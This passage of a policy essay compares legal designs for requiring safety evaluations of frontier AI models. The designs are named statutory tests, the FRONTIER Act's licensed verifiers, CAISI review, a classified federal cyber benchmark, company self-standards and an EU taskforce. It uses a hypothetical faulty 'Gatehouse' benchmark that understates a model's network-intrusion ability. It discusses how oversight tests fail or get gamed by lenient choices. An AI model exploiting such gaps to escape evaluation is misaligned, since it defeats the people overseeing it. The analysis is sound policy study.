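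Naming tests in state law could raise costs. If Massachusetts required Gatehouse and New York required a rival benchmark, a developer would have to run both, whereas it could reuse one good evaluation if neither law named a test. When OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements, it pointed to the EU's code of practice, which it had agreed to sign. That code names no benchmark. A developer can use one result in several jurisdictions only if their governments agree to accept it, and they can do that whether or not a statute names the test.

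### When is an evaluation worth requiring?

A test that reveals nothing wastes money, even if it is cheap. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) offer a way to judge whether a regulator should require a particular evaluation in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Their method builds on the EU law principle of proportionality, which requires a public measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive. Several of them, including both lead writers, work at the European AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

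An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- *Realistic*: the test reflects actual conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour.
- *Sensitive*: it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a saturated or impossibly hard test cannot.
- *Specific*: it measures something that matters to the risk, such as a step in an attack.
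- *Rigorous*: it is valid, reliable and consistent with technical standards.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusion on the business, such as demands for access to sensitive parts of a model. In the last step, balancing, the regulator weighs the information against the burden, taking into account how dangerous the model seems and how large the developer is.

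Mougan and colleagues use the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three possible tests, gives the model sections of code with deliberately planted flaws. As with easy biology tests, a model's failure is more informative than its success. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws and seems to be the most expensive. They conclude that each test can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply.

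They suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to the others only if the result is worrying or unclear. Suppose a screening test costs *c*, a full evaluation costs *F*, and screening rules out danger for a share *p* of models. Screening first costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*F* per model on average, which is less than *F* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*F*. If screening costs $10,000 and a full evaluation costs $500,000 (both invented figures), screening saves money as long as it clears more than 2 percent of models. It may not clear even 2 percent of frontier models, since the best of them already solve nearly all of Cybench.

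A law could name all three tests in this order, which would give developers a predictable first step and keep the expensive tests for models that need them. But a named test can stop meeting the criteria. Once Gatehouse is saturated, it is no longer sensitive and becomes unsuitable, however cheap it is. A better benchmark at the same price would make it unnecessary even sooner.

Mougan and colleagues do not give regulators a formula. They set no costs in dollars or euros and no minimum amount of information, and they accept that the final balance needs a value judgment. Their criteria are most useful for exposing a bad requirement, such as a duty to run a saturated benchmark, but two reasonable regulators could still disagree about whether CyberGym was worth the extra money.

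### What a developer would still not know

A named test gives a developer a procedure to follow, but it doesn't necessarily settle who pays if something goes wrong. If a developer runs Gatehouse as the law requires and criminals later use its model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence. In US courts, following a statute is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. The House amendment in Massachusetts would expressly preserve duties under other laws.

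The test could even make a lawsuit riskier for the developer. If the law required developers to report their scores but set no pass mark, a developer could lawfully release a model that had broken into 24 of the 40 networks. The hospital's lawyers would then have an official record that the developer knew what its model could do.

To give developers certainty about liability, a law needs a separate clause, which doesn't have to name a test. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which is separate from the audit law, would shield AI companies from some liability for mass-casualty harm. The news site PPC Land reports that a developer could qualify either by accepting the EU's safety and security requirements for frontier models or by making an agreement with a federal agency that includes access to the developer's models. This shield would give developers more legal certainty than a duty to run Gatehouse,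 but it would also weaken their financial reason to prevent harm.

A named test gives developers certainty only until the legislature changes it. In June, Fortune (2026) described how Colorado had weakened its 2024 law on AI discrimination under pressure from the governor. Companies that had prepared for the original text had to reconsider their plans. Replacing a named test every 18 months to keep up with the models would put developers through this repeatedly. Never replacing it would keep their legal duty stable, but they would have to run an uninformative test.

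US courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it requires. No reported lawsuit appears to have challenged the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois on that ground. The laws may be too new, since California's has been in force for less than a year and New York's has yet to take effect. California's law may also be hard to attack as vague, because developers write many of the details themselves. The Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" looks more open to a vagueness challenge if, as the trade groups argue, nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI. Legislators could fix that vagueness by specifying how auditors should work, without naming a test for the models.

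## Can tests be specified somewhere easier to change than a statute?

California's flame test and New York City's hiring formula both went unrevised for years, although neither was in a statute. So it also matters who is likely to notice that a test has failed, and whether they have to replace it.

A hypothetical fault shows how the possible designs differ. Suppose developers have to run Gatehouse, and a university group finds that its standard software cuts off long attacks, so models break into only half the networks they otherwise could. One model already on sale scored 12 out of 40 but should have scored about 24, which is above the 20 that everyone had treated as the danger mark.

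If a statute names Gatehouse, only the legislature can correct the requirement. New York took three months to amend its RAISE Act, and a year would not be unusual. Until then, the developer can comply by reporting the 12. Under a fully open duty, the developer could repair the test the same afternoon, but it might choose not to because it benefits from the low score. If it never published which test it used, outsiders would not know that the fault affected its model.

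### Licensing the people who choose the tests

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would leave the choice of tests to private "independent verification organizations" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the bill went to two committees on July 23.

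An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and how it will update them as models change. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Once licensed, the verifier judges whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. It must report at least every six months.

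Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths. He argues that technical criteria written for today's models will later have the wrong numbers or not apply at all. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, also welcomes the bill's decision not to fix one testing method in law.

The bill would deal with the Gatehouse fault quickly, without anyone having to change a regulation. Once a verifier determines that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to send the verifier a description of its response, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. The developer must send the description and the verifier's reply to the Under Secretary within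 21 days of receiving the verifier's original report, so the process takes at most four weeks. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time to check an earlier finding.

But the four weeks begin only when the verifier makes its determination, and the rules on revoking licences give it a reason to hesitate. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if changes in technology make the verifier's methods obsolete, or if a model that the verifier approved falls short of the acceptable level. In the second case, the verifier is excused only if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the shortfall was due to the developer's inaction and not to the verifier's own methods. With Gatehouse, the methods were at fault. Under a literal reading of the bill, a verifier could lose its licence over a mistake that it had found and reported itself.

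If every verifier used Gatehouse, the Under Secretary might have to revoke all their licences at once, which would leave nobody to assess the models. To avoid that, the Under Secretary would be tempted to call the test imperfect rather than obsolete. It would be easier to admit the fault if verifiers had time to replace a faulty method without losing their licences. A verifier can probably switch tests without waiting for approval, because departing from its plan is a ground for revocation only if it materially impairs the verifier's work.

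The threat of revocation is the main protection against a weak choice of test, since injured people could rarely sue. The bill makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidelines could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If those guidelines recommended the Gatehouse test, a verifier that used it would have a safe harbour, even though no statute or regulation named the test.

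Developers also choose their verifier, and may well want one that is fast, cheap and lenient. King expects competition to reward quality, because no developer would want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent, but neither measure would stop a developer from comparing several licensed verifiers and hiring the one with the easiest tests. Random assignment, which Anthropic has suggested for outside evaluators, would prevent this.

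The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks at least once a year. It sets no such schedule for the minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, where a regulator would be more likely to put a required test.

Finding the fault would not necessarily change what the developer does. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond to a verifier's report, but does not expressly penalise one that declines to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary's rules could make some of those changes compulsory. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first suspension order would lapse after 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Fathom wants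 the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

Even emergency orders have a small lock-in problem. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, the Secretary must apply them and include the results in the written finding. If an uncorrected Gatehouse were one of those methods, the finding would have to include its misleading score of 12. The Secretary could still rely on better evidence, but the developer's lawyers would cite that score against the order.

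### Giving the tests to a government agency

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government do the testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of the finished system, and could recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model but would have to publish the findings and its response.

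CAISI could repair Gatehouse and use the new version on the next model without a vote in Congress. The model already on sale is harder to deal with, because a release triggers the evaluation. OpenAI also wants periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI has certified, and one of these might reveal the error later.

The deadline is a more serious weakness. OpenAI wants a fixed legal time limit for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed the deadline, developers could release the model without penalty. Suppose the limit were 30 days, and CAISI needed 45 to repair Gatehouse and run it again. Every developer with a model waiting could release it on day 31 without a finished evaluation. The requirement would be weakest just after a test had proved faulty, when a new evaluation would be most useful.

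The Institute for Security and Technology argues that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases. It also questions whether the country needs a new private industry of assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to assess them faster and more independently.

A deadline protects developers from an agency that takes a year over a routine evaluation, and OpenAI also wants the public to benefit from quick releases. A legislature could keep the deadline but let CAISI extend it once if CAISI finds a fault in a required test. The legislature could also require the developer to state prominently that the evaluation is incomplete.

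Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give a different agency much more power. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not deploy a model commercially until it met the required safety criteria. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that the Secretary would have to set up the programme within 90 days of enactment, and that violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

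An approval requirement makes errors in either direction more serious. Until the Energy Department learned of the Gatehouse fault, it might approve dangerous models because their scores had been halved. Once it knew, it would have to stop approving models, or approve them on other evidence, until it had a sound test. The department could at least fix the test itself. But 90 days is very little time to build a whole programme, since the laboratory trial with novices took more than a year to set up and run.

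More money would help, and King says an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The current bill gives CAISI no role, but King still thinks Congress should invest heavily in its technical capacity. METR estimates that a leading biology benchmark costs $2.9 million, so $100 million would pay for about 34 benchmarks a year, with nothing left to run them. Developers could pay part of the cost. The FRONTIER Act would charge them fees to maintain a register of developers, and Congress could extend those fees to cover the upkeep of tests.

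### Keeping the test secret

The federal government already has a test that no statute describes. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". The agencies also had to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

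Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly creates no licensing system. But according to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of the benchmarking.

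Officials could replace a classified test overnight, without a public notice or a comment period. Secrecy also denies attackers a guide to useful skills.

If the agencies also replaced the questions regularly to stop developers from training for them, they would need a way to compare scores between editions. Suppose they replaced all 40 Gatehouse networks every six months and ran the same older model on both sets. If it broke into 24 of the old networks and 18 of the new ones, the new set would be harder. A danger mark of 20 on the old set would then correspond to roughly 15 on the new one (20 × 18/24). The conversion is approximate because another model might struggle with different networks, but using several older models would improve it.

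Regularly replacing the test set would not have fixed the Gatehouse fault, which is in the software that runs the networks. The same software would have run each new set and halved its scores too. Only somebody who could inspect the software, or compare the results with another test's, would have a good chance of noticing. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-benchVerified because its engineers could read the tasks. If Gatehouse had been classified, the university group could not have found its fault.

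The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the new system took shape. CAISI had published more than 40 by then. If the report is accurate, the public has lost results that could have revealed a disagreement with the classified test.

Developers worry about the opposite, that a secret test will exaggerate what their models can do and they won't be able to contest the result. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeal process developers would have and whether independent experts would take part. As long as the framework is voluntary, a mistaken score might set a developer back 30 days and lose it some government business. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a mistaken score could keep a product off the market.

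Agencies can keep the test questions secret and still publish the description of the attacker, the rules on elicitation, the scoring method and the score that counts as dangerous. A developer could see the records of its own model's attempts, with sensitive parts removed, and ask a panel of experts with security clearance to repeat the test.

An appeal process would not have caught the Gatehouse fault, however, because no developer would appeal a score that made its model look safer than it was. Someone with no stake in the score would have to check low results too. The agencies could have a second cleared team test a random sample of models with its own software, and could publish old questions after replacing them.

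Secrecy also makes industry influence harder to see. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review period, and that the president delayed signing it after industry pushback. The final order cut the period to 30 days. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reviewed a draft of the testing framework and jointly asked to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed.

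That request may well have been sensible, and developers know things about their models that officials need to learn. In a public rulemaking, though, outsiders could have read the request and responded to it. The framework also reportedly leaves out models that anyone can download, and nobody outside government can tell whether the reason was technical.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

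The "minimum standards" due under the White House accord of September 2026 are internal company standards, not government tests. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for their technical safety controls by December 31. Each company will then have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

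The companies write the standards and can change them at any time. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026) described the original accord as leaving companies to police themselves in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that learned of the Gatehouse fault could correct its standards within a day, or leave them unchanged without telling anyone. An auditor or the independent board committee that each company aims to convene in January might object, but the accord does not specify what should happen then.

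Such internal standards could still be useful later, because a regulator with six sets to compare would know much more about what is practical than one starting from nothing. But it would have to account for the incentive to keep the standards low, which Kotowski and colleagues describe.

### A European taskforce

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues propose a specialist group within the bodies that the EU AI Act created. The taskforce would develop standards for evaluating general-purpose models and keep them current. It would look for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, how easily other people can use the same test) in evaluations. The EU's code of practice now requires the first three.

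Developers would still choose their tests, but a permanent group would spell out what a good test looks like. If the university group published the Gatehouse fault, the taskforce could warn every developer and evaluator at once. Developers would then struggle to argue that the faulty version still reflected the state of the art, as the AI Act requires. The AI Office could ask for new results without anyone amending the Act.

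The taskforce would have to be faster than Europe's normal standards process. The European standards organisations missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act. Technical experts on the taskforce could work faster than a large committee, but many people who understand frontier evaluations work for developers or sell services to them. Publishing members' interests and barring them from decisions about their own employers' tests would reduce conflicts of interest, but would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

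### A minimum test and a duty to do more

A law can also combine a required minimum test with a broader duty to test for danger. An agency would choose the minimum test, and every developer would run it in the same way. The developer and an independent evaluator would then have to do whatever other testing was needed to find out whether the model was dangerous. The law would state that a good result on the minimum test does not prove compliance.

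Suppose the minimum test misses 40 percent of dangerous models and the further testing misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, only 12 percent get past both. If the developer chooses useless further tests, 40 percent get through, the same as with the minimum test alone. If the minimum test becomes useless, the further testing still catches all but 30 percent. The combination therefore gives some protection against both an outdated test and a developer that picks an easy one.

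It also produces more false alarms. If each of the two parts wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, about 19 percent of harmless models will fail at least one part (1 − 0.9²). These false alarms matter most if a bad result leads to a ban.

In the Gatehouse case, the model would score 12 on the minimum test. An evaluator who gave it a realistic attacker's budget and different software might find that the model could break into about 24 of the networks. The disagreement would be a reason to examine the test, and the evaluator could act on the higher figure before the agency had repaired the test. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent, because an evaluator who reused Gatehouse's software to save money would get the same wrong answer.

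The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this design. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and these requirements could include a test, but the verifier must still judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. King suggests another limited role for named tests. The Commerce Department would designate and update a set of benchmarks, and a high score on any of them would bring a model under the law even if the model fell below the computing threshold. An error in the benchmarks, like an error in the computing threshold, would affect only which models the law covers.

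In practice, the required minimum could still be all the testing that gets done, as largely happened with New York City's hiring audits. Someone needs to enforce the duty to do more, ideally an evaluator who must explain publicly what further testing was done and why it was enough.

An expiry date would help with slow agencies. If the minimum test lapsed after 12 months unless the agency renewed it, inaction would leave an open duty with no required test, rather than keeping the old test in force as it did with California's flame test. An underfunded agency might let a good test lapse, but the loss would be smaller if developers could keep using the test voluntarily.

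### The designs compared

| Design | Who picks the test | Who can replace it, and how fast | What discourages a weak choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test named in a statute | Legislature | Legislature, in three months at best | Debate before the vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier | Verifier, probably at once | Approval of its plan; loss of its licence |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | CAISI, once it has a better test | Published findings; other evaluators |
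| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The department, without a new vote | Oversight by Congress |
| Federal cyber framework | National-security agencies | The same agencies, without notice | Mostly checks inside government |
| White House accord | Each company | The company, at once | Auditor and board committee |
| EU taskforce | Developer, under the taskforce's standards | Developer, at once | Review by the AI Office |
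| Minimum test with a further duty | Agency, then developer and evaluator | Agency by notice or regulation; evaluator at once | Each set of results checks the other |

Replacing tests quickly makes a large difference if good replacements exist. If tests stay informative for 18 months, an agency that could switch tests in one month would require an uninformative test about 6 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a legislature that takes a year. An agency that had to go through a contested rulemaking might be no faster than the legislature.

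### How much power a legislature can hand over

In the United States, Congress can let an agency choose tests, but it has to give the agency an intelligible principle to guide its decisions. Since 2024, federal courts have also interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. If Congress told the Commerce Department only to reduce catastrophic risk, a developer could argue in court that the department had no power to require Gatehouse. The argument would be weaker if Congress told the department to select and update tests of specific dangerous abilities, and listed the qualities those tests must have.

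Private bodies raise a further problem because verifiers and benchmark maintainers don't answer to voters. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company does much of the administrative work, partly because the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the decisions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure, since the Under Secretary approves verifiers' plans and only the Secretary can suspend a model. The sponsors describe the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". A narrow power should be easier to defend in court, but it leaves less room to respond to risks Congress did not foresee.

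EU case law has limited the delegation of broad discretionary powers since 1958, so the Commission would probably have to adopt any binding decision itself, with the taskforce advising it. In both places, the legislature can decide the political questions, such as which harms matter and what happens after a bad result, and leave the choice of test to people who can revise it.

### Laws that start before the methods exist

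Even a requirement that is easy to update needs a working test to start with. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods, measures and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to build. CAISI would develop many of the methods together with the companies it measures. The Institute also points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials have still not settled which incidents companies must report.

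The worst outcome would be a period when the old rules no longer applied and the new ones did not yet work. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. If state laws were replaced before the federal system was ready, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 while CAISI was still hiring.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids requiring verification too early by tying the duty to licensing. Developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence being granted to a verifier with room for clients. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so even if that licence were granted the same day, the deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment. If no applicant had adequate methods, the Under Secretary could not grant a licence and the duty would never begin. That is better than treating a bad method as adequate, but it gives developers little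 reason to help verifiers succeed. A long wait for the first licence would matter more because the bill also bars states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks.

OpenAI's condition that CAISI must first have sufficient capacity is vaguer, because somebody has to decide when CAISI has enough. A legislature could instead start each duty once it can be carried out. Developers can already report their own tests, so that duty could begin immediately. The requirement for outside evaluations could follow once enough evaluators had qualified, and state laws could stay in force until then.

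The last step could be to require a minimum test, once it had passed checks written into the law. Two teams working separately should get similar scores from the same model, and the test should detect an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden. The teams should also use different software and show that extending the attempts further would barely raise the score. Gatehouse would have failed that last check, because its standard software cut short attacks that would have succeeded.
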